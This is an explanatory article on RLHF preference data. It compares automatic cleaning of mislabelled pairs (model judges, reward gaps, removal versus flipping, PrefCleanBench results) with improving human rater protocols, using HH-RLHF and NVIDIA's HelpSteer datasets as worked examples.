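# Cleaning preference data versus improving how raters label it

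## How preference labels are made, and two ways to improve them

Companies train chat assistants partly on human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers, then labels the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt, answers and label together form a *preference pair*. Training then moves the language model toward the kind of answer that people preferred. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most readers can tell which of two replies is more helpful, but few could write down a rule for helpfulness.

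Many of these labels are wrong. Developers who want better ones can spend money on finding the bad labels they already have and removing or correcting them, or on improving how raters work so that they produce fewer bad labels. Datasets can run to millions of pairs, far more than anyone can recheck by hand, so it matters a lot whether cleaning existing labels can replace improving how raters work.

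### One pair, from prompt to training

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public preference dataset from Anthropic. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran eight highly ranked scoring models over the dataset. For one pair, in which the user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, all eight gave the higher score to the answer that the original rater had rejected. That agreement is a good reason to suspect a labeling mistake, though the models could share a fault, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such models may differ from people's true preferences.

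Another of their examples shows what a slip looks like in words. A user who is looking for date ideas says that board games are a great suggestion and asks for others. The chosen answer goes on about board games. The rejected answer offers dancing, hiking and cooking together. It is hard to think of a reading of the request on which the label is right. (Plain mistakes like this are one of six sources of unreliable labels that they found.)

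*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced preference labels. A worker, usually doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, typed a message, and a language model returned two responses. On the helpfulness task, the worker picked the more helpful and honest response and then continued the conversation. A typical dialogue included about four comparisons. On a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The batches listed in the paper total about 162,000 comparisons.

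The interface also let workers say how strongly they preferred one response. Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers could not report a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. In training, the dog pair therefore consisted only of the prompt, the two responses, and which one the worker preferred. The record would be the same whether the worker had misread an answer, was in a hurry, or had a good reason that nobody else thought of.

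Training needs a rule that connects labels to something a model can learn. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a one-half probability of being picked. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 0.88, so the model allows for raters sometimes picking the lower-scoring one.

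A *reward model* is a language model modified to output a single score, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The developer then trains the assistant using these scores as the reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning and applies the same kind of loss directly to the assistant. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the assistant gives the answer, divided by the probability a frozen reference copy gives it. Training on each pair therefore raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

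Neither method can detect doubtful labels, and both respond most strongly to labels that contradict what the model has learned so far. Each pair pushes on the score gap in proportion to σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)). Suppose a half-trained reward model already scores the better dog answer two points above the worse one. The wrong label then pushes in the wrong direction with a weight of about 0.88, roughly seven times the 0.12 that a correct label would have. This weighting is sensible when labels are right, since a model should learn most from its errors. But once the model has begun to order answers well, it also gives mislabelled pairs more influence than their number suggests.

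### Random error, systematic error and agreement

One mislabeled pair among 162,000 has little effect, but many can matter, depending on how many there are and whether the errors are in the same direction. The *error rate*, written ε, is the share of labels that differ from the label the dataset is meant to record.

What a label is "meant to record" depends on the purpose of the rater's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Raters might extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they might have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system behaves. A label that the designers would reverse is an error by definition if raters are extending the designers' judgement, but the designers'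 disagreement doesn't show that the label is wrong if raters have their own authority. Two teams could therefore correctly report different values of ε for the same dataset.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the possibility that some labels reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. Similarly, a rater who has no preference between two answers will still click on one, and that comparison may have no right label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences. They worry mostly about value-laden or ambiguous judgements.

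*Random error* is a mistake that independent raters would not tend to repeat on the same pair, such as a misclick. *Systematic error* is a mistake that most raters working under the same protocol make in the same direction. A little algebra shows why the difference matters so much. Let p be the share of careful raters who would prefer answer y₁, and let every label flip with the same probability ε whatever the pair. The dataset will then show y₁ winning with frequency

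(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this frequency is 0.74. Most labels still favour the better answer, as they do for any ε below one half, but the estimated gap between the answers shrinks. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit 0.9 are about 2.2 points apart, while those that fit 0.74 are about 1.0 apart. More labels of the same quality make the order more certain. Systematic error breaks the assumption that flips are unrelated to the content of the pair. If most raters favour y₂ because of some misleading feature, the frequency falls below one half, and more labels from the same raters make the wrong order look more certain.

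When collecting the HH-RLHF data, Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they did not expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with broken web addresses. They could have detected a dead link in seconds but mostly did not check, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score invented links highly.

The usual check on label quality is *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often two raters give the same label to the same pair, sometimes corrected for chance. It is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answer, but raters can agree on a wrong label. Suppose two groups of raters each label 100 pairs. In the first group, each rater mislabels a tenth of the pairs, independently of the others. In the second, raters make no random mistakes, but they all prefer answers with a link, and the answer with the link is worse in 20 of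 the pairs. The second group has perfect agreement, even though its raters each mislabel twice as many pairs as those in the first.

| Crew | Two raters agree on | One rater's error rate | Error rate of a majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 82% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Shared taste for links | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A manager who chose the crew whose raters agreed with each other more often would choose the one that made twice as many errors. Voting would correct almost all of the other crew's errors but none of this crew's.

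Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem within one person. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the designers meant something else, will answer consistently on every retest but will be answering a different question. Errors from inconsistent raters don't necessarily cancel out, either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters in an analysis of existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing pure noise would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

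Annotators can also agree on a verdict that the dataset's labels can't record. Yeh and colleagues had people judge HH-RLHF pairs again, with "both are bad" as an option. For some pairs, the new annotators agreed that both answers were bad. The original labels still mark one answer in each of these pairs as better, because the original workers had to choose.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On Coyne's account, that figure is alarming if the workers were supposed to extend the researchers' judgement, but unsurprising if they were supposed to reflect a varied public. Agreement is also a fair test when raters report on facts. Oddly, the largest preference model trained on the workers' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more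 often than the workers did. The comparison was small, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, but the result fits the algebra above, in which a model fitted to many noisy labels can be less noisy than the labels.

### Cleaning, protocols and relabelling

*Data cleaning* means finding unreliable pairs in an existing dataset and removing them or changing their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) model a dataset as a mixture in which a fraction α of the pairs comes from a low-quality source. The goal of cleaning is to keep only pairs from the high-quality source. Their α is broader than ε because it also includes pairs with a correct label but a poor prompt or poor answers. Every method they review identifies suspect pairs and then treats them.

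For the dog pair, identification could be a unanimous vote by the eight models against the label. The treatment could be deleting the pair or *flipping* it, which means swapping the chosen and rejected answers without asking a person. Yeh and colleagues flip a pair when every model contradicts its label, because they think such a label is probably a human mistake.

A *rater protocol* is the set of decisions made before rating begins, including who rates and what instructions, answer options, tools, pay and checks are used. Coyne sorts these decisions into selecting raters, instructing them, validating their work, and combining several judgements into one. In commercial work, much of the protocol is written into a contract. Lambert describes a buyer and a data vendor agreeing on long instructions that cover many corner cases, then using the first weekly batches for calibration and expecting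 to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. A better protocol might have caught the dog label when it was made. For instance, the interface could have prompted the worker to look again whenever every reward model in a panel disagreed with the worker's choice, one of the changes Yeh and colleagues suggest.

The rater can be a language model instead of a person. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now take their labels from a strong language model that rates other models' outputs. A *model judge* is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. It also has a protocol, which consists of the choice of model, the prompt and the order of the answers.

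*Relabelling* means obtaining a new judgement, from a person or a model, on a pair that already has a label. It lies between cleaning and protocol. It is a repair, because the prompt and the answers already exist and only the label is in doubt. But the repair consists of collecting a judgement, and somebody has to decide who gives it, with what instructions and for what pay. Send the dog pair to another worker on the original interface and a misclick will probably disappear. Send a pair with a dead link to that same worker and the old mistake will probably come back, now with two votes behind it. (Relabelling overlaps with flipping when a model judge supplies the new verdict and no person reviews it.)

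### What "substitute" means

Cleaning substitutes for a better protocol if it yields as good a trained model for the same money. The weaker claim is that cleaning helps, meaning that a model trained on the cleaned data beats one trained on the original data. People easily infer the stronger claim from the weaker one, but even if cleaning helped every time, a better protocol could still yield a better model for the same money. Testing whether cleaning helps only requires training on the original and cleaned versions of one dataset and comparing the models, as Yeh and Li do for 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Testing substitution also requires a model trained on labels that raters produced under an improved protocol, with equal budgets for cleaning and for the protocol.

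Comparing the two methods at equal cost also depends on which labels the developer already owns. A developer with a million doubtful labels has already paid for them, so it compares only the cost of cleaning them with the cost of collecting new ones. But a developer with no labels has to include the price of buying cheap labels in the cost of cleaning. Quality also has to be measured independently of the labels being cleaned, using something such as a small set of carefully verified *gold labels*. A test set labeled by the same raters would reward a model for learning their mistakes.

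There are three views on how to spend a budget for preference data. Some people would clean the data afterwards, arguing that automatic methods can now find and treat enough of the bad pairs to make the original raters' failings tolerable. Others would improve the labelling protocol, arguing that the worst errors come from how raters are asked and equipped, and that later processing cannot recover a judgement nobody properly made. A third group would buy more cheap labels, arguing that volume and variety are worth more than either cleaning or a better protocol. Bai and colleagues took roughly this approach with HH-RLHF, hoping that the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve them about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

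## The case for cleaning labels after they are collected

The first argument for cleaning is that it is cheap. A developer who already owns a large preference dataset can have a model check every pair. Yeh and Li put the cost of running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, over the roughly 160,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF at about $350, or about a fifth of a cent per pair. At that rate, a million pairs would cost about $2,200.

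Paying people to label data costs far more than cleaning the labels afterwards. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Civil Comments, a set of about two million online comments. Jigsaw, a Google unit, paid people 1.5 cents per judgement to rate the comments in seven categories of toxicity. With ten judgements per comment in each category, the total came to roughly two million dollars. Preference judgements probably cost more each, because raters have to read a prompt and two long answers instead of a single comment.

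Cleaning can also improve labels that a company has already bought, which a better rater protocol cannot do. The company can clean the same data again whenever a better model comes out.

### How models find suspect pairs

The simplest way to detect wrong labels is to use a model as a judge. Yeh and Li gave GPT-4o each prompt with its two answers and asked it to score each answer from 1 to 10. They randomized the order of the answers because a judge's verdict can depend on which comes first. If the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one, they treated the label as wrong.

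Another detector, the *reward gap*, needs no outside model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. For every pair they then computed

gap = the average, over the ten models, of r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

A model can be used to find wrong labels in its own training data as long as most of the labels are right. It learns the patterns of the majority and only partly fits the exceptions, so it tends to score the rejected response above the chosen one when the label is wrong.

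About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative gap. In one of them, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the gap is −5.86. In another pair, with a gap of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine and both answers only ask what kind.

As a check, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest. So if GPT-4 is usually right, a strongly negative gap is good evidence that a label is wrong, but a gap just below zero is very weak evidence. The "quarter" includes both kinds of pair, so it isn't the share of labels that are wrong.

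The weakness of the reward gap is that the models learn from the same labels they are used to check. In HH-RLHF, for example, the few workers who checked the invented links could look like the careless ones. A committee of outside reward models partly avoids this problem because its members learned from other data. Yeh and Li chose six public reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a leaderboard for such models. They tried acting only when all six voted against a label, and acting when at least four did.

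The remaining detectors are rules of thumb about data quality. Two methods use a model to tag each prompt by topic and intent. One keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts, which are those with the most tags, and the other keeps the 6,000 most diverse, which are those that add new tags. Neither method uses the label. Other methods use *instruction-following difficulty*, which is the perplexity of an answer given its prompt, divided by the perplexity of the answer alone. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A ratio above one means that the prompt did not make the answer easier to predict, so the two may not belong together. A low ratio means the pair is too easy for a model to learn much from.

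### Removing and flipping

Once a detector has flagged a pair, the developer can remove it or flip its label, which keeps the data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on only the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps, and these models did worse than guessing on the validation set. Flipping those labels made the models considerably better, but they note that flipping works "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

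Flipping flagged labels takes a more accurate detector than removing them does. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 25,000 pairs, of which 15,000 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 5,000 wrong labels among 75,000, an error rate of 6.7%. Flipping them corrects 15,000 labels but makes 10,000 correct ones wrong, which leaves an error rate of 15%. If only 10,000 of the flagged labels are wrong, removal still lowers the error rate from 20% to 13.3%, but flipping raises it to 25%.

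Flipping reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removing flagged labels reduces the error rate as long as they are wrong more often than labels overall, though it also throws away good data. And flipping can only repair a pair in which one answer should be preferred. If both answers are harmful, the model learns something bad from either order.

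### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li combined these detectors and treatments into 13 methods and compared them on four datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, which has about 55,000 training pairs. People and models together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 73,000 pairs on harmful requests. People labelled HelpSteer2, which has under 9,000 pairs.

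For each method and dataset, the researchers cleaned the data, fine-tuned Llama3-8B (an open model from Meta) to imitate the chosen answers, and then trained it further with DPO. A label therefore determines both which answer the model imitates and which answer DPO favors. A reward model that was not used in the cleaning then scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores, which can be compared within a column but not across columns.

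| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
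| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts, keep | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most diverse prompts, keep | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

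Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Flipping the labels that GPT-4o judged wrong lowered it on all four. Five detectors were tested with both removal and flipping, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. However, 30 of the 52 scores for cleaned data were lower than the score for the same data without cleaning.

To see why removal did better, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions, or requests for a list of product descriptions that supplied no product data. The answers were generic or made up, so ranking them either way was of little use. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping had made them wrong.

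Their explanation for the single judge's weaker results is less convincing. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge will keep the pair about half the time, while a committee's votes will be mixed, making the pair more likely to be removed. But if six models vote at random, four or more will oppose the label only 34% of the time, so a committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

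Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms and with four other base models of one to about seven billion parameters. Removal after a majority vote raised the average reward in 37 of the 44 further cases, including every case on HH-RLHF. Even with rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 4.24 to 5.39. Most of the failures were on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The worst was on HelpSteer2 with the CPO algorithm, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

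Some of the results are hard to explain. The unanimous rule removes only some of the pairs that the majority rule removes, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF the average reward fell to 3.27 under the unanimous rule and rose to 8.48 under the majority rule. Yeh and Li give no error bars from repeated training runs, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. For the reward gap, they tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result in the table. On HH-RLHF these four runs scored 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. A difference of a few tenths on that dataset probably means little, but the majority vote's gain of 1.29 is much larger.

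Using prompt tags to keep only 6,000 complex prompts discarded over 96% of HH-RLHF, yet the model improved from 6.00 to 6.72 without any label being corrected. Some of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts, or even from training on less data. A model trained on a random subset of the same size would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

### When models grade models

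In PrefCleanBench, models both cleaned the data and graded the results, so a bias shared by the cleaner and the grader would look like an improvement. Suppose reward models generally score long answers slightly too high. A committee of them will tend to vote against the labels of workers who preferred the shorter answer. Removing those pairs produces a wordier assistant, which another reward model then scores higher, whether or not readers like it better.

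Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two more reward models. Under both, flipping labels based on GPT-4o's judgment still gave worse results on every dataset, and the majority vote still gave better results in seven of eight cases. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on the choice of grader, but it does less to rule out shared bias, because one of the two graders belongs to the same model family as a committee member.

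The comparison between flipping labels and removing pairs gives a better reason to think that shared bias doesn't explain everything. Flipping a label moves the data further toward the committee's preferences than removing the pair does. If the grader simply rewarded agreement with the committee, flipping after a majority vote should have scored higher than removal, but it scored lower on all four datasets. The advantage of removal over flipping is therefore probably the most trustworthy finding in the benchmark, more so than the size of any gain.

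The other measure in the benchmark, the *win-tie rate*, is easy to misread. GPT-4o scored answers from the model trained on cleaned data and from the model trained on the original data, for 200 test prompts, and the rate is the share of prompts on which the first model won or tied. Yeh and Li treat 0.5 as the line between success and failure. But if a share t of the comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the rate is

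t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2,

which is above 0.5 whenever there are any ties. The majority vote's lowest rate in the main experiment was 0.65, on UltraFeedback. With 30% ties, that is exactly what two equally good models would get, and the paper doesn't report the share of ties. Unanimous removal on PKU-SafeRLHF had a rate of 0.525 even though it nearly halved the average reward. With only 200 prompts, each rate also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

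GPT-4o also cleaned the data in two of the methods it graded, using the same instructions for both jobs. The criteria in those instructions include "level of detail" as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, which could favour longer answers. The models trained on data cleaned by GPT-4o had win-tie rates between 0.47 and 0.73 and came first on none of the datasets, so any bias GPT-4o had towards them can't have been very strong.

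Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones on only 50 HH-RLHF prompts. Each verdict compared answers from two models, one trained on the original data and one on the data cleaned by majority vote. They report high agreement after correcting for chance, but give no figure. Fifty comparisons on one dataset could rule out a judge that is badly wrong, but not one with a moderate bias toward longer answers.

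None of these measures shows how well the detectors find wrong labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they could not measure recall (the share of wrong labels that a method catches) or the false positive rate (the share of correct labels that it flags). They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified at least some of the labels. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, because a minority's honest preference can look just like a mistake.

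### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the error rate vary widely with the method. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives 20% to 40% as the usual range for real preference datasets, a figure from 2024 work by Gao and colleagues. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that only 6.09% of pairs in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF are noisy.

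Zhu and colleagues used a detector to find wrong labels in safety data. It converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the texts with the most similar vectors, and checks whether their labels match. It estimates how many labels are wrong from the overall pattern of matches, then flags about that many texts, choosing those whose labels fit worst with the labels of similar texts. Across 11 datasets, it flagged between 2.22% and 15.11% of labels, with an average of 6.16%. People did not verify all of the flagged labels.

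The highest figure, 15.11%, is for Anthropic's harmlessness data, and it comes largely from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. They split each preference pair into two conversations and labelled the less harmful one "harmless", even when both were harmful. When they kept the pairs whole, the detector flagged 5.4%. Training Llama2 on the cleaned pairs instead of the originals raised its test accuracy at picking the more harmful dialogue from 63.7% to 70.3%, but the test labels had changed too. On test pairs whose labels had not changed, a fairer comparison, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.2%.

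Zhu and colleagues also had in-house annotators check some of the detector's work on Civil Comments, so theirs is one of the few studies that allow a rough estimate of recall. The annotators re-examined 1,000 comments that the detector had flagged for a wrong toxicity label and 1,000 that it hadn't. They found 415 errors in the flagged group and 189 in the other. The paper reports a hit rate of 69%, because the detector had caught 415 of the 604 errors.

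That figure greatly overstates the detector's performance, because flagged comments made up half of the sample but under 5% of the dataset. Scaled to the whole dataset, the annotators' findings imply that the detector caught wrong labels on about 2% of all comments and missed them on about 18%, so it finds roughly one error in ten. Flipping every flagged label would also spoil more labels than it corrected, since only 415 of the 1,000 flagged labels were wrong.

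The detector did much better in a different check in the same paper. An annotator judged 200 randomly chosen toxicity labels after reading ChatGPT's explanations, and found that cleaning raised their accuracy from 91% to 95%. This implies that about 9% of the original labels were wrong, while the in-house check implies about 20%. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. The annotators in the two checks probably applied different standards because they followed different protocols. So even measuring how well cleaning works requires a good rater protocol, at least for a small set of gold labels.

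### Cleaning with newer models

Later work has mostly made cleaning more selective. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rated the prompt in every pair of five public DPO datasets for quality and difficulty, and used a reward model to check which answer was better. It then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs that did well. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but models trained on it did better in tests across 14 benchmarks and eight models. This required no new human labelling. However, UltraMix draws on all five datasets, so some of the gain may come from variety rather than the removal of bad pairs.

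Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tried to avoid sending every pair to an expensive judge. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they found 15 others with similar prompts. They measured how likely a small model was to pick the labelled answer, first with no example and then with each of the 15 labelled pairs as an example. They flagged the pair if the examples raised or lowered that probability by an unusual amount. Screening all 160,800 pairs took under ten hours on a single GPU. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, then examined each flagged pair beside the similar pair that contradicted it most. It confirmed errors among the flagged pairs 2.2 times as often as among randomly chosen pairs.

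After Song and colleagues flipped or removed the bad pairs and retrained with DPO, the model's accuracy at ranking the two answers in each test pair rose modestly, by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The gains were similar when they skipped Gemini and used the cheap filter alone. So for this dataset, using a strong model to confirm each suspect pair seems to have improved the trained model little.

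Measurements during training suggest one reason the gain was so small. At an early stage, 56.7% of the confirmed errors were pulling against the direction in which the model was moving, compared with 37.0% of clean pairs. But the model went on to rank the answers as labelled in only 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. If DPO already resists many isolated mistakes, removing them can't help much.

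The test data also contained errors. Song and colleagues ran the same audit on HH-RLHF's test split, and trained models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the errors it confirmed. The figure was 87% to 95% where three leading models from different developers all judged the label wrong. A developer who measures cleaning against the original test labels will therefore underestimate its benefits. Retraining on cleaned data gained 3.1 to 3.5 points on the test pairs whose labels Song and colleagues had repaired, although models again decided which labels to repair.

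## The case for improving how raters work

A preference label depends on what the rater knew, was asked to judge and had time to check. If a worker can't follow either of two proofs, the label on that pair is a guess, and no later step can turn it into the worker's judgement. If a cleaning model relabels the pair, the new label is the model's opinion, and if that opinion is good enough to train on, the developer didn't need the worker. On this view, human labels are worth buying only if they contain something the model lacks, so the developer has to get it from raters while they are judging.

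Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to measure. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper about chatbots that defer too readily to users, reports a study in which paid raters graded model responses. The median item would take about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but the median rater spent 49 seconds on each item. Some people read faster than that, but the 49 seconds also included thinking and answering, and a finished label doesn't show whether the rater read the whole response.

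### What each part of a protocol is for

Selecting raters carefully helps prevent mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes contractors who reviewed code for a median of 50 minutes per task. They had experience with Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed, and extra time did not make up for it. A company can avoid some of these gaps by keeping a separate pool of raters for each subject.

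Instructions and examples determine what a label means. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked the raters of code to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. They then trained a reward model on those labels alone and tested it on JudgeBench, which measures whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The model was right on 54.8% of the coding questions, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the science labels. The gap is probably five questions, since the published coding scores are all multiples of 1/42. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the weak result. If so, the raters did what NVIDIA asked, and a cleaning model that judged only correctness would have changed good labels.

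The answer options determine which judgements a rater can report. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie, to stop raters from avoiding a choice. Raters could also answer that neither response was valid, which the HH-RLHF workers could not do.

Whether to allow ties is less clear. Forcing raters to choose can produce labels that reflect no preference, which worried Ghafouri and colleagues. This may be why *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of serial drama, lets its human raters answer "hard to distinguish". But HelpSteer2-Preference raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and they still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. Forcing a choice therefore seems to reveal some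 small but real differences.

Grades can also determine how much the model learns from each pair. Bai and colleagues collected the strength of each preference but mostly ignored it in training. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied each pair's usual loss by the preference strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%, a modest gain from information the rater can give with one click.

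Written justifications make labels easier to audit. A reviewer who sees only the rater's choice can't tell a misreading from an unusual but sensible taste, and a sentence or two of explanation often shows which it was. The justifications did not help as training data, however. A model trained to write the justification before the verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, and one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. Having to explain a choice may also make raters more careful, but neither score measures that.

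Asking several people to rate the same pair removes mistakes that the raters don't share. *DramaGrow* collected five ratings for each of 135 pairs. All five raters agreed on 81 pairs, four agreed on 33, and only three agreed on 21. A dataset with one rating per pair would have differed from the majority on about 11% of pairs.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured the gain against gold labels in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people check whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five was right 80.6%. If every rater had the same independent 25% chance of error on every sentence, a vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. So the raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, and adding more of them would have helped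 less and less.

Giving raters a way to check responses would remedy some of these shared errors. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines encouraged raters to search the web, which would expose the invented links that Anthropic's workers often preferred. The guidelines also banned raters from using language models.

### HelpSteer as a worked example

NVIDIA has built three generations of these datasets and published its methods in unusual detail. For the first, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) hired about 200 American raters through Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates took an English test and then a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. Those who passed then graded responses one at a time for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and at least two other people reviewed each annotation.

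This care did not produce very good training data. NVIDIA's researchers found that Llama-3-70B reward models trained on HelpSteer or HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60% on Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, scored above 80%. HelpSteer2 combined several independent ratings of each response and discarded outliers. It also had different prompts and responses, so better labelling can't explain all of the improvement, but the comparison suggests that screening and reviewing raters is not enough.

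HelpSteer3-Preference applied the approach to harder material. It has 40,476 samples, with three to five raters for each, and used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. Scale AI supplied the raters for the English material, and a firm called Translated supplied the rest. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often called it "slightly better". The easier prompts in other languages could explain this, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently. If so, the preference strength a rater reports depends partly on which vendor trained them.

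The dataset's headline measure of agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.890, is easy to misread. Weighted kappa corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. NVIDIA's researchers calculated it after they had removed much of the disagreement. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference paper shows the effect of each step:

| Ratings included in HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa |
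|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.489 |
| Only the three closest ratings per task, without tasks where those three differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without tasks that average out to a tie | 0.878 |

Raters initially agreed only moderately, and filtering then raised the agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same first two steps, and also dropped any sample that at least one rater had marked "neither response is valid".

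The filter is weaker than it looks. The grades run from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, so at least three of any five raters must favour the same answer, and their grades can't be more than two points apart. A task with five valid ratings can therefore never fail the test for disagreement. If five raters picked grades at random, keeping the three closest would still give a weighted kappa above 0.8. (The raters were clearly not picking at random, or the first figure in the table would be near zero.)

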